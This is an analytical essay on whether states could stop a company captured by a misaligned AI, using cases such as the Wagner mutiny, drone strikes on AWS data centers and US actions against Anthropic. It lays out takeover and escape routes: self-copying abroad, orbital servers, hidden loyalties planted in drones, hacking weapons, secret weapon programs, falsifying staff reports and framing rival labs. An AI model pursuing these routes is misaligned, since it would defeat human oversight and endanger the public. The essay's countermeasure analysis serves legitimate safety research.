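Russia's Wagner Group, a mercenary company under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, is a recent case of a private army turning on the state that paid for it. Wagner did some of the heaviest fighting in Ukraine. In June 2023 the Defense Ministry told all such units to sign contracts with the ministry by July 1, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence.

On June 23 Prigozhin sent his men back into Russia. By the next morning they held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia directed much of the war, and a column was driving toward Moscow. The column shot down several aircraft and met little resistance on the ground. About 200 kilometers from the capital, Prigozhin accepted a deal arranged by the president of Belarus and turned the column around. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the Russian state took over Wagner's heavy weapons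 and many of its fighters.

Wagner, a private army, got that far in a day because few soldiers were willing to stop it. But no large army unit joined it, and Prigozhin had no plan for governing a country of more than 140 million people. Wagner also depended on the state it was threatening. Vladimir Putin said the government had paid it about 86 billion rubles, or roughly $1 billion, in a single year, and most of its ammunition came from the Defense Ministry.

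An AI leading Wagner's march on Moscow might have turned back for the same practical reasons, but it would not have done so for fear of its own death. It would also have needed Wagner's experienced fighters and armored vehicles, which a cloud provider doesn't have. The mutiny is therefore better evidence about a captured arms company than about a captured Amazon or Google.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

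In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's cloud data centers, after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* dates all three attacks to March 1, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* dates two of them to March 2. The explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

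Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling. A region is supposed to keep running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, so basic services such as storage, databases and rented servers failed there. Customers of three large Emirati banks had trouble using their accounts. The ride and delivery app Careem and the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan also reported disruptions.

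Amazon told customers to move their work to other parts of the world. It still had 37 disrupted services in the UAE on April 30 and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September it abandoned part of the recovery. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had restarted elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The others lost data permanently, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

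Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military does run some work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes interrupted any of this work. An Air Force contractor said the Pentagon keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

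Iran's Revolutionary Guard later gave another reason, describing a further attack on Amazon's Bahrain site as retaliation for assassinations (Ynet, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). The Guard also named 18 technology companies as targets. Some of its claims are doubtful. It said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the Dubai authorities denied this (China Daily, 2026). In July it said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, but neither Amazon nor the two governments involved had confirmed this when Euronews published *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The July attack seems to have had no effect on service, because Amazon had moved its customers out long before.

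### What an attack on data centers can achieve

The strikes confirm Karnofsky's point that dependence on servers is a weakness. A data center is large, hard to hide and easy to disable. Guards, fences and cameras protect it from intruders but not from aircraft, and its cooling units and generators are often in the open. An attacker who destroys enough of the cooling can shut down the whole site, even if the servers are undamaged.

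But the strikes did not seriously weaken Amazon. It has 39 regions around the world, and *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) found in the first days that the disruption was local, unlike the worldwide failures that faulty software has caused. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes global as well as local disruption, though nearly all the named services that failed were in the Gulf. Amazon waived its March charges in the two regions at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to *A regional cloud outage turns into a long reconstruction job* (Developments Today). That is less than 0.4% of the $42.2 billion its cloud business took in during the second quarter, though it does not include the cost of the buildings and machines.

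Many of the customers who left the damaged sites moved to other Amazon regions, so the attack destroyed Amazon's property but left them dependent on the company. If an AI had been running Amazon, it would still have had access to most of their systems. It could also have saved itself the same way, by copying its files to another continent after the first explosion.

A large AI could not keep running at full strength just by copying its files, though. It needs many specialized chips, which companies keep in fewer places than ordinary servers. Governments that destroyed the largest sites might leave the AI with far fewer copies, thinking more slowly, even if they could not find every copy. They would have to strike most of the sites at about the same time, and some would be in countries that refused to help.

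Governments that attacked data centers on their own soil would also be attacking their own economies. Iran had little to lose when Emirati banks went offline, but if the US government bombed data centers in Virginia, it would disrupt American hospitals, banks and agencies. It would have reason to try gentler measures first, such as sending in engineers or cutting the electricity, and it might wait too long. A government that had already moved its essential services elsewhere could act much sooner, which is another benefit of the backups that protect customers from a cut-off.

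The attacks may also bring companies closer to having weapons. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, has suggested that data centers in the Middle East may need missile defense, and the UAE is considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A state would probably own and operate any missiles. If it let the company's AI control them because human operators were too slow, a captured company would gain an air defense that could also fire on its government's aircraft.

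### Data centers in orbit

A company could try to put its machines where soldiers can't easily reach them. The start-up Starcloud put one Nvidia AI chip into orbit in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to work as data centers. Google plans to test two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. Sunlight provides steady power in the right orbit, but the satellites need large radiators because there is no air to carry heat away.

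Armies could still attack such satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, and anyone with a good radar can predict a satellite's path. Shooting down thousands of satellites would take more anti-satellite missiles than any country has, and the debris would endanger the attacker's own satellites. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many at once. An American test in 1962 damaged about a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

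A government would find the launch sites and ground stations easier to attack than the satellites. Starlink satellites last about five years, so a similar fleet would shrink unless the company kept launching replacements. A company that lost its launch sites and ground stations might keep its AI running in orbit for a few years, but the AI would need a way to communicate with the ground to affect anything there. It could send signals directly to small receivers, as Starlink does, which would be harder for a government to stop than signals sent through a few dozen ground stations.

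### Hidden control of drones and robots

Since a company can't defend its property against an army, an AI that wanted to survive discovery might try to get armed force of its own. *AI-enabled coups* describes one way, where the maker of military AI builds a secret loyalty into the systems it sells. A captured company that supplied drones, or the software that flies them, could install such a loyalty through an ordinary update.

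Hidden control of a supplier has worked as a means of attack before. Israeli intelligence set up front companies to sell Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in them. It detonated the pagers in September 2024 and rigged hand-held radios the next day, killing dozens of people and injuring thousands. Hezbollah had inspected the pagers and found no explosives. The operation took years and a state's resources, and it could work only once, because the survivors threw their devices away.

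A hidden instruction in a drone would face the same limit, since an army would ground every drone of that type after one attacked its own side. Before then, soldiers would have to charge the batteries, load the weapons and carry the drones to where they were needed. Most small drones fly for less than an hour. An army also keeps much of its ammunition locked up in guarded bases, away from the machines that fire it. If the AI waited for a large exercise or a war, many drones could be armed and in the air at once, but it could not keep them flying unless people or other robots kept supplying them.

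General-purpose robots would ease that problem because they could load and charge one another. They would still need electricity and spare parts, and most robot makers buy motors, sensors and batteries from other firms, many of them Chinese. The danger would grow considerably once armies had robots that could run a whole base, particularly if one company made all of them. No single company supplies every major army, and rival powers avoid each other's equipment. The US military, for example, is barred from buying Chinese drones. To seize control worldwide this way, an AI would therefore need to capture several suppliers or gain access to weapons that its own company did not make.

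### Breaking into autonomous weapons

The AI could try to take over those weapons by hacking them. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that Pentagon testers had regularly found serious weaknesses in new weapon systems. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. AI models have since taken over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, but that doesn't show that they could take over a weapon system.

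Intercepting a weapon's video is easier than taking control of the weapon. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that Iraqi fighters had recorded live video from US drones with a cheap commercial program, because the video was not encrypted, but the fighters could not steer the aircraft. A drone that receives orders by radio may be easier to hijack than a missile that has no connection to any network until a crew plugs it in. To reach the missile, the AI would need a technician's laptop, a maintenance update or a crew member who could be bribed or fooled.

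A cloud provider or maker of operating systems has an advantage here because military contractors use its products to design weapons and store the weapons' software. It might plant a flaw months before the contractor delivered the weapon. But different weapons run different software, so the AI would need a separate attack for each, and it would have to test those attacks without access to many of the real machines. An attack that worked in the laboratory might fail in the field and warn everybody.

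Like the hidden instruction, a break-in gives the AI control of weapons on somebody else's territory, where crews can pull out batteries, cut fuel lines or refuse to reload. The AI would not control older weapons that need a person to fire them, and armies will keep many of these for years. But if the AI only wanted to stop an army from reaching a few data centers, it would not need to use the captured weapons for long. Disabling them might be enough, and that is much easier than using them to fight.

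### Weapons developed in secret

Finally, the AI might design a new weapon and have its company build it. This is the most common route in the scenarios, with swarms of tiny drones or an engineered disease as the weapon. An AI would be best at the design, but making the weapon requires materials, equipment, a workplace and, until robots are good enough, human workers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had all of these in the early 1990s. It owned businesses and land, recruited trained chemists, and bought chemicals through its own companies. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 22 people and injured thousands. But the factory it built to make sarin by the ton never worked properly. Neighbors complained of fumes, and in January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of the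 chemical near the site. The cult hurriedly destroyed most of its stock, then made a new, impure batch for the subway attack when it expected a police raid. Police arrested its leader within two months of that attack.

A better chemist would not have prevented the smell or the newspaper report, but an AI might have chosen a weapon that was easier to hide, such as small drones. Ukraine's security service spent about 18 months preparing an attack in which it smuggled 117 of them into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks, whose drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. In June 2025 the drones flew out of the cabins' roofs and destroyed or damaged a number of Russia's long-range bombers at air bases thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Russia went on fighting, and still had other bombers and its nuclear missiles.

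A delivery company or a robot maker could store and move far more drones than that without looking suspicious. Explosives would be harder to explain, because in most countries a buyer needs a license. The company would also need somewhere to test the weapon and someone to build the first machines. An AI could divide the work so that each supplier or employee saw only a harmless piece of it, as the Omegas do with their scattered engineers. That would slow the work and leave more people who might later compare what they know.

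Making a disease would take less space and fewer materials than building a drone fleet, but a disease would be of little use for ruling people. It would also kill the workers who maintained the AI's power plants and chip factories. By the time the AI no longer needed those workers, it would already have solved most of the other difficulties of making weapons.

A secret weapon also deters no one. To make a government leave its data centers alone, the AI would have to reveal the weapon, prove that it worked and convince officials that they could not destroy it first. A company with buildings in many countries could spread the weapon among them, so its worldwide reach would help more here than its income. But each site would still be on land that some government's soldiers could enter.

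## The legal record: how governments order, seize and break up companies

Governments can usually control a company by sending it an order, without using soldiers. The company obeys because courts, banks and police would act against it if it refused. Political scientists disagree about how far this still applies to the largest technology companies.

### Do technology companies share power with states?

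*Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* sums up Bremmer's 2021 argument that a few companies have become sovereigns of a kind, because they own the digital space in which people increasingly live, and they write its rules. His main example is how companies responded to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without any government telling them to, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their services, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used.

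Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered that states would probably still prevail. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reprints an extract in which he points out that companies owe privileges such as limited liability to governments. The Chinese firm Huawei suddenly couldn't get chips because a government had blocked the sales. Drezner, in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, adds that Elon Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and then had little choice but to accept the European Union's rules.

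The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bremmer concedes that companies' servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory, and mainly doubts whether governments are able and willing to use the power this gives them. By 2025, in *The Technopolar Paradox*, he had concluded that China's government had taken full control of its technology firms, while some technology leaders in the United States were trying to take over the state instead of escaping it. He cites Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump and a Republican Congress and received wide authority over federal agencies. But Musk left the government in May 2025 and was quarreling with Trump within a week, which suggests that his authority depended on Trump's support.

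Cases in which a government and a company disagreed are better evidence of whether a company alone is enough, because a captured company that ruled through friendly officials would already have the state on its side. The most relevant case is Anthropic's, because the US government acted against this frontier developer twice in four months.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum on February 24, 2026, with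 a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The formal supply chain label followed on March 3.

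The label rested on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had misused a law that Congress wrote to prevent sabotage by adversaries. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. Anthropic lost in Washington on September 25, when an appeals court upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,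 thought in November that the full court would probably grant one.

The Washington ruling would make a captured company easier to exclude. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explains that the majority considered what a supplier does, regardless of its motive. Under the ruling, a company can count as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the department considers unreasonable. Officials would not have to prove that an AI had hostile goals, or even know that it did. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant only deliberate subversion by deception, which would be much harder to prove.

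The government had said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company could do so. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the questions users ask it, change it or shut it down, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it. An army that holds its own copy in this way is safe from a sudden cut-off but less safe from a secret loyalty, which would come with the copy and might pass the tests.

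The ban also left Anthropic mostly intact. The company lost the US government as a customer but kept its models, staff and rented chips, and it released a stronger model in November.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The second action was much broader. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls require a company to get a license before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad.

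Two days after the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards (known as jailbreaking). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request for feedback. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that senior officials spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and a second model for everyone.

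In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The administration blamed the company's reaction to the warning, which a senior official called reckless, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

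Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises.

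The legal basis was weak in several places. The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a license. Officials have often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says one covering every foreigner is unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for barring Canadian civilians.

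The law firm Mayer Brown also doubts that the department has any power over remote access. A customer who types a question into Claude never receives the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software over the internet is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. An essay from the Harvard Law Review discusses whether officials could have put the models on the regular list of controlled items instead. That was unlikely, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

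These doubts did not slow the order. The shutdown came about a day and a half after Jassy's warning, and the company complied before anyone had argued the law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the decision as arbitrary, since the government had no agreed test for when a model is too dangerous to release. Arbitrary decisions are a poor way to regulate AI, but this one is evidence that the American government can act against a frontier developer before it has proof.

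The order would have done much less to a misaligned AI that had captured its developer. It restricted who could use two models, but did not require Anthropic to delete them, stop its American employees from using them or hand over its computers. An AI in control of the company could have kept working on the same machines for 18 days, made the promises Lutnick wanted and regained its customers.

Since then the government has tried to see models earlier. In August it finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers have no real choice about taking part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. A review before release might catch a dangerous skill, but it would not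 necessarily cover what a company's AI does inside the company.

### Seizures and forced sales

In some of the scenarios, presidents use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, on AI companies. Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it on Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it can force a developer to supply a model on terms the developer rejects. Presidents have lost court cases over emergency control of private companies. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his general powers as president. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he returned the mills.

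Legislatures can quickly give a government a power it lacks. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, the British Parliament passed a law in one day that let the government run British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe, where the Chinese owner was preparing to shut the blast furnaces. The furnaces kept burning because the government secured the coking coal and iron ore that the owner had stopped ordering, and because the plant's workers stayed on the job.

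The Dutch government had a harder time with Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that also has a Chinese owner. On September 30, 2025, the economics minister used a previously unused 1952 law to give himself a veto over the company's decisions, because he feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under an administrator.

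The Dutch authorities now controlled the headquarters, but about 70% of Nexperia's chips were packaged at a factory in China. China blocked exports from the factory, and its managers told employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Carmakers in several countries ran short of chips that cost a few cents each. The minister suspended his order on November 19, after seven weeks. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company and kept the chief executive suspended.

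The Chinese government has faced little resistance from Chinese companies. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticized the country's financial regulators. His payment company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai stock exchange stopped the sale the next day. Regulators then made Ant reorganize under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion six months later.

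A forced sale can take much longer, even when a law requires it. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline for about half a day. Trump then told his officials not to enforce the law, and extended the deadline five times while he looked for buyers. A group including the software company Oracle took over the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company.

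### Antitrust cases

Antitrust law, which restrains monopolies, gives governments their most drastic power over a company's size, but they use it slowly. The Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and broke it up in 1984. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split up, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

The recent cases against Google, Meta and Amazon have followed the same pattern. In the Google search case, a judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024. A year later he refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors and give up exclusive contracts. A second judge found in April 2025 that Google also had illegal monopolies in advertising technology. Meta won its case. The government had accused it of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors, but the judge thought that by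 the time he ruled, Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube.

The EU's Digital Markets Act was supposed to be faster, because it sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. It came into force in November 2022, and its main duties began to apply in March 2024. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated violations, but its first fines under the law, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, were far smaller. In November 2025 the Commission began examining whether to apply the law to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which it hoped to decide in about a year.

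| Case | First formal step | Time until a decision took hold | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | November 2020 | 1 day | Founder gave up control in January 2023 |
| Nexperia | September 2025 | 1 day | Court ordered an investigation in February 2026 |
| Anthropic export controls | June 2026 | Hours | Lifted after 18 days |
| TikTok | April 2024 | 21 months | New owners since January 2026 |
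| Apple and Meta, EU | March 2024 | 13 months | Both companies appealed |
| Google search | October 2020 | Almost 5 years | Both sides appealed in early 2026 |
| Meta, US | December 2020 | Almost 5 years | The government lost and appealed in January 2026 |
| Amazon, US | September 2023 | None after 3 years | Trial set for February 2027 |

The fast actions support Walt, because leaders who decided that a company threatened security or their own authority stopped it within days, even on doubtful legal grounds. The slow actions fit Bremmer better, since five years of litigation left Google and Meta as large as before. Much of the delay comes from the rights that courts protect, and an AI could exploit those rights by having the company's lawyers appeal every decision. If AI progresses as fast as the scenarios assume, a five-year case would end too late to matter.

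A break-up might also fail to remove the AI. When AT&T split, each successor received its own buildings, lines and staff. But if a court split a captured company, each piece would need software to run on and might take a copy of the same AI. The copies could go on working together, though they would have to persuade several boards of directors instead of one.

### A company that gives no reason for an order

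Each of these governments reacted to something it could see, such as a contract dispute, a reported flaw, a foreign owner or a rude speech. A captured company could avoid provoking a reaction by paying its taxes, answering regulators promptly and accepting whatever terms the army proposed. The Pentagon banned Anthropic for refusing to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. A misaligned AI in charge of Anthropic would have had good reason to agree, because that would have put the company's models into more military systems.

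But officials don't need to understand the danger fully before they act. The Commerce Department moved on a single report, and the appeals court in Washington said judges owe the government more deference on national security. A report from an engineer who noticed unexplained computing use, or from a customer who found odd code, might be enough. Suppliers may be especially useful witnesses, because they can see how much power and hardware a customer uses, whatever its managers say. The tip about Fable 5 came from a company that both invests in Anthropic and supplies its computers.

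The same low threshold could help a captured company against its rivals. An AI good at finding flaws could discover a jailbreak in a competitor's model and have its company report it truthfully to the White House. Officials acting within a day would have little time to consider who benefits from an order against the competitor. The government would then remove the competitor's product for weeks, and that product might be one of the few systems able to recognize that the AI is misaligned.

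### Who carries out the order

On June 12 Anthropic's employees switched off two models within hours. In a company captured by an AI, staff might give the same command, but the AI might run the systems that carry it out. Customers would notice if a public service stayed on. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the AI was still running on the company's own machines, and staff would be reading reports that the AI could alter. Lawful control of a headquarters can fail even when the disobedience is open, as it did at Nexperia's Chinese factory.

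A government can avoid this problem by giving its orders to the businesses a company depends on. The TikTok law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user, so Apple, Google and Oracle had to decide whether to keep serving the app. Banks can freeze a company's accounts, and network operators can disconnect its cables. A utility can also cut its power, which is one of the levers Singh and Reuel list.

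Utility workers can cut a data center's power by opening a switch at a substation by hand, without touching the company's software. Most data centers have diesel generators, but these usually hold fuel for a few days at most, and police can stop the trucks that refill them. Some newer AI sites burn gas in their own turbines, which depend on a pipeline that someone else can close. Cutting power is a crude measure because it also cuts off every hospital and bank that rents machines in the same building. A government could limit this harm if it had a list of which buildings hold AI chips and which hold ordinary servers, but few governments do.

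Police can arrest the people an AI needs, even though they can't arrest the AI itself. In September 2021, after Russian officials threatened Google's local employees with prosecution, Google and Apple removed an opposition voting app from their Russian stores. France arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024. A month later, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid requests.

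Such pressure works because employees fear prison more than their employer. It would weaken as robots replaced guards and technicians. Arresting executives could backfire in a captured company, since they may not know about the capture and may be best able to help investigators shut the AI down. Offering them immunity in exchange for passwords and building plans would probably achieve more.

### When the government needs the company

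The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, because it had built them into its work. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran even as the department labeled Anthropic a risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by late April. If a misaligned AI captured a company with products this useful, some officials would argue on the company's behalf.

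War could make judges even more reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of suppliers. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court said judges should not manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". That deference hurt the company in this case, but it would protect a supplier the military wanted to keep.

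CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* asks whether a state is sovereign if a private firm can limit its use of a decisive military technology. The American government could still call itself sovereign in February because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Cotra fears that a government could come to rely on one developer for all its defenses, and such a government could not have imposed the ban. A government's power over a captured company may therefore depend more on the number of competent rivals than on any of its laws.

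If no rival could take over the work, a government might seize the company and keep it running, as Britain did with British Steel. Steelworkers knew how to run a blast furnace without the owner, but a cloud company whose engineers had handed their work to an AI might have nobody who could run the control plane without the AI. The government would then have to keep using it. Governments could prepare by requiring companies to practice running essential services with the AI switched off, and by keeping a list of former engineers who could return.

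### Countries with only a branch office

Most governments could not issue any of these orders to a company's headquarters. An American cloud provider's headquarters is under US jurisdiction, and a Chinese provider's is under China's. Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. During the June suspension, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". They had lost access to a product because of a decision they had no part in, and they would have been equally unable to order a shutdown that Washington opposed.

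A country can still penalize a foreign company for defying it. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office after refusing orders from a judge, Alexandre de Moraes, to block accounts. Moraes ordered the country's internet providers to block X and froze the bank accounts of Starlink, which has the same owner. Starlink first said it would not block the site, then did. Moraes let X return after 39 days, once it had blocked the accounts, named a legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines.

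Brazil succeeded because X wanted Brazilian users and the advertising money they bring. A misaligned AI that still needed income would face the same pressure. But blocking a social network causes fairly little disruption, and no country has yet blocked a provider that its own ministries rely on to operate. Even a successful block would protect only the country that imposed it, because the AI's main data centers would be in other countries.

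Several states acting together could do more. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International operated in about 70 countries and split its business between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so that no single regulator saw all of it. Regulators in several countries, led by the Bank of England, closed its main offices together on the afternoon of July 5, 1991. By then BCCI had hidden enormous losses for years, despite repeated warnings.

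Police have used the same method against software. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers worldwide. They then used Emotet's update channel to send the infected machines a file that deleted the program. A new version appeared ten months later. Emotet's servers were also much easier to seize than a large company's data centers, and no government depended on them.

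Joint action against a captured company would need the participation, or at least the consent, of the country where it is headquartered, and rivalry between states makes that hard to get. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* describes states forming "techno-blocs" to secure chips and AI for themselves, outside the international institutions where they might coordinate. China might welcome the closure of an American company, but it would be very unlikely to shut a Chinese data center at Washington's request, especially if American officials could not show their evidence.

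The states would also have to keep their plan secret until they acted. The regulators who closed the bank in 1991 could plan by telephone because the bank had no access to their calls. Officials planning to close a cloud provider would have to avoid its email, video calls and logins, which are the only ones many ministries have.
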